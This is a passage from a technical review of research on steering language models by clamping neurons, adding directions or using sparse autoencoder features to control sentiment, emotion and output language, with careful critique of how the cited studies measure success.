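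Almost half of the drop in accuracy on SST came from commas. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Replacing the entire hidden state at each comma with an average comma's state lowered it to 81%, so for this task the sentiment direction accounts for nearly everything useful that the model stored there. Tigges and colleagues found that the model stores the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark that follows and uses it later. In stories about characters who love or hate parties, changing the punctuation affected the prediction about as much as changing the phrases themselves (37% and 38%). The position of an intervention matters as well as its direction, because changing the activations at the word "hates" in a late layer would leave the copy at the comma intact.

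Tigges and colleagues also steered generated text. They prompted GPT-2 small or a similar model with a glowing film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the direction in the first layer. The continuations became steadily more negative and remained mostly coherent, which is better evidence of gradual control than setting OpenAI's sentiment unit to two values. The researchers gave more weight to the exchanges between real texts, because adding a vector can push the hidden state outside the range the model normally produces.

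### Emotion directions against random ones

Comparing a chosen direction with random ones is fair only if the interventions are equally large. Two studies from 2026 show how much this matters.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, averaged a model's hidden states over about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category. He took the direction along which the nine averages differed most, then removed it at every layer and token while the model read sentences from SST-2, a two-class version of SST.

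| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average change with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | −0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | −0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | −0.08 points |

These results come from a classifier, not from the models' own answers. Radwan trained it on the intact model's activations and then applied it to the altered model's. He set the component along the direction to zero rather than to its average. If the component is normally far from zero, this shifts every sentence's activations by a similar amount, which could push most sentences to the same side of the classifier's threshold. An accuracy near 50% could therefore mean that the threshold no longer fits, even if the remaining activations still separate positive from negative sentences. Radwan reports an effect in Qwen3-8B of 196 standard deviations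 of the random results, but that standard deviation comes from only three random directions.

Adding the direction during generation produced a very different pattern of results. In Llama and Mistral models, the strength of the addition correlated with the sentiment of the resulting text, at 0.37 to 0.45 in the three models for which Radwan gives exact values. In Qwen and Gemma models, the correlation was below 0.05. He therefore could not steer the model family that lost the most when the direction was removed. As with neurons, damage from removing a direction does not guarantee that adding it gives control.

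Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed directions for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models. They removed all eight together from one layer, asked the model whether tweets were positive or negative, and compared the loss with that from removing eight independent random directions. Removing the emotion directions looked about ten to twenty times as harmful, but it also changed the activations far more. In the smaller model, the emotion directions accounted for 4.66% of the activations' squared length and the random ones for 0.77%. In the larger model, the figures were 8.10% and 0.35%. The researchers then removed only part of the emotion component to make both changes the same size.

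| Model | Loss from full removal, emotion | Loss from full removal, random | Extra loss from emotion at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.33 points | 0.78 points | 2.39 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.67 points | 0.46 points | 1.10 points |

The emotion directions still mattered more than random ones, but by much less. On SST-2 the extra losses were only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But matching the sizes is a severe test. Squared length grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the matched intervention removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. The results therefore do not show that the whole component is unimportant, though they suggest caution about the very small effects that Radwan and Tigges et al. report for random directions, because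 removing a random direction probably changes the activations less than removing one found from real text.

Khan and colleagues matched vector sizes in their steering test too, scaling each added vector to 5% of the length of the activation it changed. They measured each vector's effect on the log-odds of "positive" over "negative". Their first vector was the average of the four positive emotions' directions minus the average of the four negative ones. On tweets, it had an effect of 0.28 in the larger model, compared with 0.59 for the strongest of 50 random directions.

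The vector's cosine similarity with a direction computed from sentiment labels was only 0.17, slightly lower than that of one neuron out of 25 in the invented example. A single direction accounted for more than 99% of the variation in neutral texts' activations. When Khan and colleagues removed this direction from the vector, the similarity rose to 0.66 and the effect to 1.21, enough to multiply the odds of "positive" by about 3.4. The direction computed from sentiment labels had an effect of 1.31. A difference of averages can thus contain a large component that has little to do with the intended property.

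### Which neurons write an emotion

A direction describes what changes in the hidden state but not which parts of the model produce the change. Wang and colleagues used the output weights of MLP neurons to work backwards in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They first had the model respond to everyday events in one of six emotions, with instructions such as "Always reply in anger", and computed a direction v for each emotion at each layer. A neuron's contribution to the emotion is then

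contribution = gⱼ × (wⱼ · v)

A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and its output vector points along v. Wang and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring neurons in every layer at the last token of the prompt. Most of the effect came from the top two to four neurons per layer, or 56 to 112 in the whole model. Zeroing 128 per layer had little more effect, and zeroing random neurons had almost none.

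The effect was a lower total projection onto the emotion directions, not a change in the text. Some reduction was inevitable because the researchers had ranked the neurons by their contributions to those projections. But the ranking did not guarantee that so few neurons would matter, so the result is good evidence that the contributions are concentrated. It is not evidence that the model needs those neurons to write an angry reply, because the instruction was still in the prompt and the model could access it again through attention as it wrote.

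To control the emotion of the replies, Wang and colleagues removed the emotion instruction and added differences in mean activation to about 560 selected neurons and attention heads across all layers. The method resembles Antverg and Belinkov's shifts more than clamping a single unit. GPT-4o-mini judged that the tone matched the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies, compared with 98.96% when the model was simply instructed and 91.22% with a steering vector.

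Surprise accounted for almost two-thirds of the steering vector's shortfall. The vector produced it 67.7% of the time, while the selected components produced it 100% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing neurons, because the researchers added the steering vector at a fixed strength in only ten middle layers, whereas the selected components were in all 28. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering vectors produced happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions, but the figures alone don't establish the cause.

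### Learned features and models built to be steered

Sparse autoencoders, the second networks through which Brinkmann and colleagues controlled tense and number in translations, brought back the practice of setting one unit at a time. Xie sets out how such a network computes the strength f of each feature:

f = ReLU(a · h + b)

Here a and b are trained weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A sparse autoencoder is in effect an extra layer of neurons that researchers attach to a finished model. Training keeps most features at zero for any given token, which encourages each one to stand for something specific. Clamping a feature changes the hidden state just as clamping an MLP neuron does, with the feature's direction in place of the neuron's output weights. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet and could make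 the model write about the bridge by clamping it.

Takahashi and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this approach. If no feature corresponds to a concept, researchers can't tell whether the autoencoder missed it or the model doesn't represent it. Also, autoencoders that start from different random weights find different features in the same model. They instead train the language model itself to have sparse hidden states. After every layer except the last two, a TopK language model keeps the 64 largest of its 1,024 or 2,048 activations and sets the others to zero. Training begins without this restriction, which takes full effect after a fifth of the steps.

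The coordinates of the hidden state now have a special status, because the model selects among them one by one. By the end of training, neuron 894 responded to the word "work" in nearly every layer. Takahashi and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Once upon a time" and steered it by adding between 5 and 30 to one neuron at every token. Unmodified, the model wrote about two brothers. With neuron 894 raised in layer 22, it wrote about a power plant and the people working there, though the text soon became repetitive. Raising a neuron for numbers produced little except number words, such as "seventeen", "five" and "fourteen". The paper includes only one sample for each neuron and no success rate, so the evidence for control is about as weak as it was for the sentiment unit in 2017.

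The restriction also raised perplexity on held-out text from 9.3 to 11.6 in the larger of the two 24-layer models. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64.1% to 32.6% in that model and from 56.3% to 30.5% in the smaller one. Guessing would give about 25%. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that sparsity does not materially harm performance. Their results on some other tests support this, but the ARC-Easy results do not.

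### Features, differences of means and prompts

Whether a learned feature steers better than a difference of means depends on the task. According to Radwan's summary of *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark with 500 concepts, simple supervised directions steered models better than sparse autoencoder features. These directions had the advantage of 100 to 1,000 labelled examples per concept.

Xie compared the two approaches on formatting rules in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. Each steering method had to make the model follow a rule that the prompt did not mention. The prompts in the last column contained a full instruction for every rule except JSON, a format for structured data, for which the prompt contained only the extra word "JSON".

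| Rule | Difference of means | Best single feature | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6% | 43.9% | 67.1% |
| Lower case only | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% |
| Capitals only | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of 80 to 90 prompts, so the two steering methods differed by about three prompts on lower case. The difference of means was clearly better on JSON. Both methods beat the prompt on lower case without a written rule, which favours steering, though a more emphatic instruction might have closed the gap between prompting and steering.

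A feature's label was a poor guide to its effect. The best feature for capital letters had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements. Three features with labels related to JSON had success rates of 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%. Xie found no useful feature for rules about including or avoiding particular words, because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction.

Xie also tried to make Gemma-2 models reason step by step about arithmetic. Adding a feature's direction at constant strength made the model repeat one word, as in "Since Since Since". He therefore added it strongly at first, then reduced the strength to almost zero within about nine tokens. The table shows accuracy for Gemma-2-9B on two sets of word problems, GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP.

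| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 22.3% | 64.7% |
| Difference of means | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| One feature | 49.1% | 68.6% |
| The word "First" supplied | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| The word "to" supplied | 48.7% | 67.5% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 69.6% | 80.6% |

The difference of means more than doubled accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on SVAMP. It consistently made the model begin with "First", and supplying that word by hand had almost the same effect on both tests. Steering with the feature likewise gave results close to those from supplying "to". Since the addition fades so quickly, it may do little more than choose the opening words, after which the model continues as it would have anyway. Both steering methods scored at least 12 points lower than giving the model eight worked examples.

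## 2024–2026: switching the output language with language-specific neurons

While many researchers moved on to steering vectors, others kept setting neurons directly, now to change the language in which a model writes. Output language is a convenient test of control because it is usually clear whether a paragraph is in French, whereas people can often debate whether a review is negative enough. A classifier such as fastText can label the language of thousands of texts automatically, though it doesn't check whether they make sense. Controlling the language is also useful in practice because models sometimes reply in the wrong one. Meta's Llama 2, for example, tended to answer Chinese questions in English.

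### Clamping 2,000 neurons

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted Suau and colleagues' expert-unit method. They ran several models on 500 texts in each of six languages and scored every neuron by how well its activation separated one language from the rest. They averaged each neuron's activation over a text instead of taking its peak because they wanted neurons that respond to a language throughout the text. They kept both the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons, since a neuron whose activation drops whenever the text is French is as informative as one whose activation rises. They then clamped all 2,000 to their median values on text in the target language. These neurons make up 0.9% of the smallest model's neurons and 0.15% of Llama-2-7B's.

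Each model then wrote 100 texts per language without a prompt. The table shows the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | Unmodified | Top 1,000 clamped | Bottom 1,000 clamped | All 2,000 clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

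The low-scoring neurons were sometimes essential. BLOOM wrote Chinese in 1% of texts with only the high-scoring neurons clamped and in 89% with only the low-scoring ones clamped. Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, was much harder to switch. Its success rates ranged from 7% for French to 50% for Chinese.

These percentages overstate the share of useful texts. The printed Spanish sample from XGLM is just a list of South American countries in which Paraguay appears three times. Clamping far more neurons made the text collapse altogether.

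Translation is a stricter test because the output also has to preserve the meaning of the original sentence. Kojima and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B to translate 100 English sentences "into a target language" without naming one, then repeated the test with prompts that named German or Japanese. Each cell shows the percentage of outputs in the language the neurons are specific to, before and after clamping.

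| Neurons clamped | No language named | "Into German" | "Into Japanese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0 → 66 | 96 → 99 | 0 → 2 |
| Spanish | 4 → 77 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |
| French | 1 → 58 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 |
| Japanese | 0 → 58 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 99 |
| Chinese | 1 → 76 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 96 |

Clamping could set the output language when the prompt didn't name one, but it rarely overrode a language the prompt did name. Kojima and colleagues suggest that naming a language activates that language's own neurons, which offset the clamped ones. The exception was Chinese, which replaced Japanese in 96% of outputs. The researchers note that these two languages share more neurons in this model than other pairs do.

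Clamping the German neurons also made translations worse when the prompt already named German, lowering BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. When the prompt named no language, clamping raised BLEU from 2.6 to 17.7, still far below the 32.8 achieved by naming German without clamping. In BLOOM, clamping raised the share of German outputs from 0% to 56%, but BLEU stayed at 1.3 because the model often wrote something unrelated to the source sentence.

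### Language activation probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the selection method that most later studies use, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It starts from pₖ, the share of tokens in language k for which an MLP neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each pₖ by the sum over all languages gives shares qₖ that add up to 1. Then

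LAPE = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

This is the entropy of the shares. It is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language and highest if it is equally active in all of them. The table shows the calculation for two invented neurons and three languages, using natural logarithms.

| Neuron | p for English, French, Chinese | q for English, French, Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06, 0.68, 0.06 | 0.075, 0.85, 0.075 | 0.53 |
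| B | 0.60, 0.66, 0.54 | 0.33, 0.37, 0.30 | 1.10 |

Neuron A is a candidate French neuron. Neuron B is active on French text almost as often as A, but its LAPE is close to log 3, the maximum for three languages, because it is nearly as active on the other two languages. A neuron with a hundredth of A's activation probabilities would have the same LAPE as A, although it would almost never be active. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's activation probability to exceed a minimum in at least one language (0.515 in the largest Llama 2 model). Among the neurons that pass, they select those with the lowest LAPE, up to 1% of the total.

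LAPE measures how often a neuron is active in each language, not how much it affects the output. It also tends to miss neurons that are active in every language except one. With the seven languages in the study, a neuron equally active in six and inactive in the seventh has a LAPE of log 6, or 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95. Kojima and colleagues' results for BLOOM suggest that neurons whose activation falls in the target language can matter a great deal.

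Tang and colleagues calculated LAPE from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. In Llama-2-70B they selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million MLP neurons, mostly in the first and last few layers. Each language had about 5,000 to 6,000 of these neurons except English, which had only 836, perhaps because most of the training text is English.

Zeroing a language's neurons worsened the model's answers in that language, but also in related ones. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the score for French answers from 4.19 to 2.50, and zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered it to 2.57. Zeroing random neurons barely changed it (4.22).

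To steer the output, Tang and colleagues raised each neuron to its average activation for the target language. On average over six languages, the share of answers in the right language rose from 70% to 96%, and the quality score rose slightly, from 3.79 to 3.95. This was an easy test, because the questions were already in the target language. The evidence for switching is a single example. They silenced the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones, and the model answered a Spanish question in fluent Chinese, apart from the first word, "Time".

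### What "over 90%" means in the amplification study

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, compared ways of choosing the new value. They used LAPE to find neurons for 18 languages in two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3, a family trained mainly for Southeast Asian languages. They computed the new value in four ways:

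- They averaged a neuron's activation over each sentence of a reference corpus in the target language, then clamped the neuron to the maximum of these averages.
- They clamped it to the median of the same averages.
- They clamped it to its own highest activation in the test sentence.
- They added that highest activation to the neuron's current value.

They report that the values from the reference corpus shifted the language in over 90% of cases on average. The test used statements of fact with the last words missing, such as "Dublin is the capital city of". It compared the model's probabilities for the answer in the original language and in the target language:

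δ = log p(answer in target language) − log p(answer in original language)

An intervention succeeds if δ increases. Suppose that "Ireland" has a probability of 60% and its Chinese equivalent 0.001%. Raising the second figure to 0.002% counts as a success, even though the model is still far more likely to write "Ireland", so the success rate does not measure how often the model switches language. In Gemma 2 2B, amplifying the English neurons and setting them to zero both scored 100% for shifting Indonesian statements towards English answers.

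The comparison between methods is still informative. For the shift from Indonesian to Tamil in Qwen2.5-0.5B, setting the Tamil neurons to either reference value scored 100%, while setting them to either value from the test sentence scored 1%. This is probably because Tamil neurons barely respond to an Indonesian sentence, so even their highest activation in it is too low to help.

To show whether amplification produces usable text, the table gives the study's BLEU scores for English-to-French translation before and after clamping the French neurons to the corpus maximum.

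| Model | French not named in the prompt | French named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8 → 9.1 | 26.5 → 25.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6 → 4.5 | 41.9 → 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 → 12.9 | 13.9 → 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 → 28.2 | 27.2 → 27.1 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | 1.4 → 19.8 | 18.2 → 18.4 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | 0.3 → 25.0 | 30.5 → 29.1 |

In four of the six models, setting the neurons worked nearly as well as naming the language in the prompt, or slightly better. In the two Gemma models, it worked far worse. A model could score perfectly on the first test and still translate badly. In Gemma 2 2B, the shift from Indonesian to Russian answers scored 100%, but translation from English to Russian scored 0.4 BLEU with the Russian neurons clamped, compared with 13.7 when the prompt named Russian.

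Rahmanisa and colleagues also tested whether amplification makes a model better at other tasks. An earlier paper, *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), had studied only interventions on the neurons of the task's own language. Rahmanisa and colleagues tested the neurons of other languages as well. The table gives the range of average changes in accuracy over the six models, in percentage points.

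| Task | Neurons of the task's own language | Neurons of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Regional knowledge (Include-lite) | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (XWinograd) | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

Some languages gained up to 10%, but the average gain was about one point at best. Amplifying another language's neurons mostly made performance worse, so this isn't a way to transfer a model's English abilities to a language the model handles badly.

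### Neurons compared with autoencoder features

Many of the same researchers then compared language-specific neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to features and found 540 language-specific ones among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. That is an average of 36 for each of 15 languages. Since setting an MLP neuron amounts to adding a vector, they could steer with neurons and features in the same way:

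new MLP output = MLP output + α × (highest activation) × (direction of the neuron or feature)

They applied this to all of a language's features at once, in every layer that had any. Suppressing the features (α = −0.2) raised perplexity mainly in the target language. Suppressing neurons had a weaker effect that spread more to other languages. Activating the features (α = +0.2) could make the model much worse at predicting text in other languages, as expected if the intervention pushes it towards the target language.

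The comparison favors features in one respect, because Andrylie and colleagues kept only features specific to a single language, while standard LAPE also selects neurons that two languages share. Some of the neurons' wider effects may therefore come from the selection rule rather than from using neurons. The features weren't perfectly specific either, since one "Japanese" feature responded strongly to parts of Bulgarian words.

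When the model wrote without a prompt, raising α made the target language appear more often but also produced more incoherent text. Andrylie and colleagues counted any text containing the target language as a success, which is more lenient than Kojima and colleagues' classification of whole texts. Several of the printed samples begin in English with a request for Python code, then switch to Spanish, Russian or Japanese.

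### Steering methods from 2026

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) developed Neural FOXP2, a method for making Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama-3 8B. It uses an autoencoder to find features that are more active in the target language and raise the probability of its words. It then pushes those features along their main directions of change from English to the target language, and subtracts a component that favors English. The language scores in the table of main results run from 0 to 1 and by default cover only the first eight tokens of the output.

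| Method | Hindi score | Spanish score | Leakage from Hindi to Spanish | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt: "Answer in Hindi" or "Answer in Spanish" | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Random features | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Neural FOXP2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Neural FOXP2 switched the language far more often than random features did, with little leakage. The low score for the prompt is surprising, since Llama-2-7B wrote German or Japanese in at least 96% of translations when Kojima and colleagues named the language, although the tasks differ. According to the paper's abstract, performance on Hindi and Spanish tasks improved, but the table shows a tiny loss. The table's caption mentions a comparison with LAPE-style neuron steering, but the table has no figures for it, so the paper doesn't establish that Neural FOXP2 is better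 than setting neurons.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) examines the autoencoders, most of which are trained on English text. The researchers trained two sets for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, identical except that one was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia in many languages. They steered with the difference between the mean feature activations for one language and those for all the others.

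They also proposed a rule for choosing the layer. At each layer they calculate f, the share of variation among the language vectors that lies along a single common direction, and treat 1 − f as a measure of how distinct the languages are. They choose a layer where the two are equal (f = 0.5), reasoning that steering needs both a shared representation of meaning and enough information to tell languages apart.

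Their main test gave the instruction in one language and steered the output towards another, for every pair among 20 languages. This is much harder than Tang and colleagues' test, in which the question and the target language matched. In Gemma, the multilingual autoencoders gave better control of the language and better translations and summaries than the English-only ones. In Llama, the gains were smaller and mainly in quality rather than in how often the output was in the right language. The main results are reported relative to publicly available autoencoders, so they measure the benefit of multilingual training rather than the overall success rate.

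### A whole text compared with a single word

Researchers have set many more neurons to switch the output language than to change tense, number or gender. For the latter, Bau and colleagues overwrote one to five of 500 neurons, and only at the word they wanted to change. To switch languages, Kojima and colleagues clamped 2,000 neurons, and Tang and colleagues activated about 5,000 to 6,000 for most languages. The three studies set similar shares of their networks' neurons, mostly between 0.1% and 1%.

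A text's language is in some ways easier to change. Nearly any sentence has an equivalent in another language, but many Spanish nouns have no equivalent in the other gender. A change of language can also reinforce itself, unlike a change to a verb in a translation, because once a model has written a few words of French, it is more likely to continue in French.

But when the prompt named a language, the output language was harder to change than tense. Overwriting a single neuron gave half to two-thirds of verbs the desired tense, even though the source sentence specified another. When the prompt named German, clamping 2,000 neurons for any other language switched at most 3% of the outputs. These results aren't directly comparable, because Bau and colleagues searched for the value that worked best, while Kojima and colleagues used medians from ordinary text. More extreme values might have overridden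 the prompt, but would probably have reduced the quality of the output.

Whether the input already specifies the property may therefore matter more than whether the property belongs to a word or a whole text. This would fit the results of Klerings and colleagues, who found tense harder to control when the model had to repeat or convert a given sentence than when it wrote its own.

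## Why setting a neuron fails or changes more than intended

Clamping Llama 2's French neurons almost never produced French when the model was prompted to translate into German. The conflicting instruction caused that failure, but others come from how the network stores and processes information, and they can occur without a conflicting instruction.

### Several features in one neuron

Setting a polysemantic neuron changes every feature it helps represent. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm if each feature is rare, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

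*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies how the rarity of features affects tiny networks with ten features and five neurons. As the features became rarer in the training data, neurons went from representing one feature to being polysemantic, or representing several. When each feature was present 5% to 8% of the time, the network stored eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron helps represent four features, and changing it affects all four.

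Choosing a better direction than a single neuron helps, but superposition limits how much. Suppose two neurons hold three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Raising the second neuron until B has increased by 1 also lowers C by 1. Moving along B's direction instead lowers A and C by 0.5 each for the same increase in B. In the earlier example with 25 neurons, a perfectly chosen vector disturbed nothing else, but only because the other features lay at right angles to it, and three directions can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions.

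Sparse autoencoders are designed to give each feature its own unit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) measured how often different concepts strongly activated the same units. The overlap was smaller in autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features than in the original model, but some units still responded to more than one concept.

A neuron with a single clear role can also be a poor target. For example, the gender neurons that Veloso and Schütze silenced affected the output after "sister" as well as after "nurse".

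### Backups and counterweights

Ablating a neuron may have little effect because other neurons carry the same information, as with the sentiment unit. The effect can also be small because other components change their contributions after the ablation, which researchers call self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, another layer's effect grew and partly made up for the loss. This happened even though Chinchilla's developers had trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout of causing such compensation, because it might teach a network to cope with missing components.

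A network can appear to repair damage even when no component takes over the lost work. In an example adapted from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an early component adds 1 to a word's score, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher zeroes the early component, the later one has nothing to respond to, so the score falls by only 0.3, which looks like a repair of 0.7. The paper traces part of self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons that behave this way. Another part comes from normalisation, which rescales the hidden state and so enlarges the remaining contributions when one disappears.

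Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether such components switch on in response to damage or are active all along. Four language models judged statements true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, setting one MLP neuron to its value from the partner statement, which had the opposite answer, cut the model's preference for the right answer by about half. The preference, summed over a true and a false statement, fell from 7.78 to 3.67 in score units, so changing this neuron did not reverse the average verdict.

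The researchers then moved the main neuron or neurons of each model through a series of values and measured the contributions of 81 later units. Each contribution approximately followed a straight line:

contribution = constant + γ × λ

Here λ is 1 at the main neuron's normal value, −1 at its value on the partner statement and 0 halfway between. A backup that switched on only after damage would produce a flat line followed by a bend. Lines fitted to the contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

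The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was positive for 16 of these, which pass on the main neuron's signal. The other 52 are counterweights, which oppose that signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is this drop in opposition. The evidence is good for their task, but they selected the units for their association with words about truth and falsity and looked at only one answer token. True backups may exist among the components they left out.

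Counterweights could also limit attempts to strengthen a property. The experiment did not test values above λ = 1, but if the same lines continue there, turning a neuron up also increases the counterweights' opposing effect, which cancels part of the change.

### Values the network never produces

An intervention can create an abnormal state even if it uses only normal values. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal states. Copying the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough such replacements will produce a state outside the normal region, unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons' axes. This applies to the counterfactual replacements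 in the gender study as well as to clamping.

Grant and colleagues call an abnormal state harmless if what is abnormal about it does not affect the later layers. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a route through the network that ordinary text never activates. Such a route can produce the expected answer, which misleads the researcher into concluding that the model normally works this way.

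Setting a neuron to zero or to its average can be surprisingly extreme on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. They give the formula

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the value the researcher sets, m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two partner statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. Take an invented neuron with a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing it gives λ = −2 on the true statement, well past the value for "false". On the false statement it gives λ = 2, which makes the signal for "false" stronger than normal. Setting the neuron to an average of 2 is neutral for this pair. But for a pair with values of 2.6 and 2.2, the same average gives λ = −2 on the true statement. Ablation thus makes a change of a different size in every sentence, and the researcher chooses none of them.

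In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions depend on abnormal routes. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such routes in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each planted unit a threshold just above anything the test prompts produced, so the units stayed inactive until an intervention pushed the network into an abnormal state. When an intervention changed the answer, they switched the planted units off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had depended on the planted route.

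The distance from the altered hidden state to the nearest normal states was a poor test for edits that succeeded by the wrong route. On a task with "he" and "she", its AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. A better test clamped the later neurons to the ranges they occupy in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was abnormal.

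Optimised interventions were especially prone to the problem. The researchers planted routes in some models that pushed neurons out of range, then searched for the direction that changed the answer most effectively. The planted routes dominated 81% to 100% of the successes on the gender task. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on out-of-range activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one test of subject-verb agreement, in which the search could not use the directions that normally carry the information. These results suggest that the problem is uncommon for ordinary interventions, at least in the forms this test can detect. But Liu and Chen changed whole states or directions, and did not test single neurons clamped to values as extreme as the −50 in the Chinese translation model.

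### Changes that are too small or too large

Small changes to a hidden state often have almost no effect on the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the hidden state in an early layer towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured the effect near the end of the network. The effect stayed small at first and then rose steeply. They asked whether the network tolerates some directions less than others, using pairs of directions for concepts such as gender and wealth. If a and b are the parts of a push along the two directions, and a₁ and b₁ are the pushes that each direction needs alone to produce a large effect, their model predicts that a combined push reaches the same effect when

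(a / a₁)ᵖ + (b / b₁)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, neither direction is special. Concept directions gave a p of about 2.3 in six models, while random directions gave about 2. At 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. Concept directions do seem to be special, but only slightly by this measure.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, offer an explanation for the tolerance of small changes. They drew a circle through a real activation x in the direction of a vector u with length 1:

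state(θ) = |x| × (cos θ × x/|x| + sin θ × u)

The researchers ran points on this circle through several layers and measured how quickly the output moved as the angle θ increased. Where the output moves slowly, the layers leave nearby states closer together than elsewhere on the circle. Real activations lay in these slow regions, which the researchers call basins, and the output moved fastest about 90 degrees away on either side.

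Circles through two real activations usually crossed a fast region between them, so each activation had its own basin. Artificial activations with the same averages and correlations generally shared a basin. In a test with 128 new pairs, the height of the barrier between the two activations distinguished real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model.

On this account, a small change leaves the state in its original basin, and the later layers shrink the difference. A larger change moves the state over the barrier into another basin, where the same layers help maintain the new behaviour, but an even larger change can overshoot. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by adding an English-to-Chinese vector to Llama 3.1. Their adaptive method chose the strength for each token so that the state landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table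 shows the model's most probable next token on 10,000 tokens from each source. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, don't belong to a particular language.

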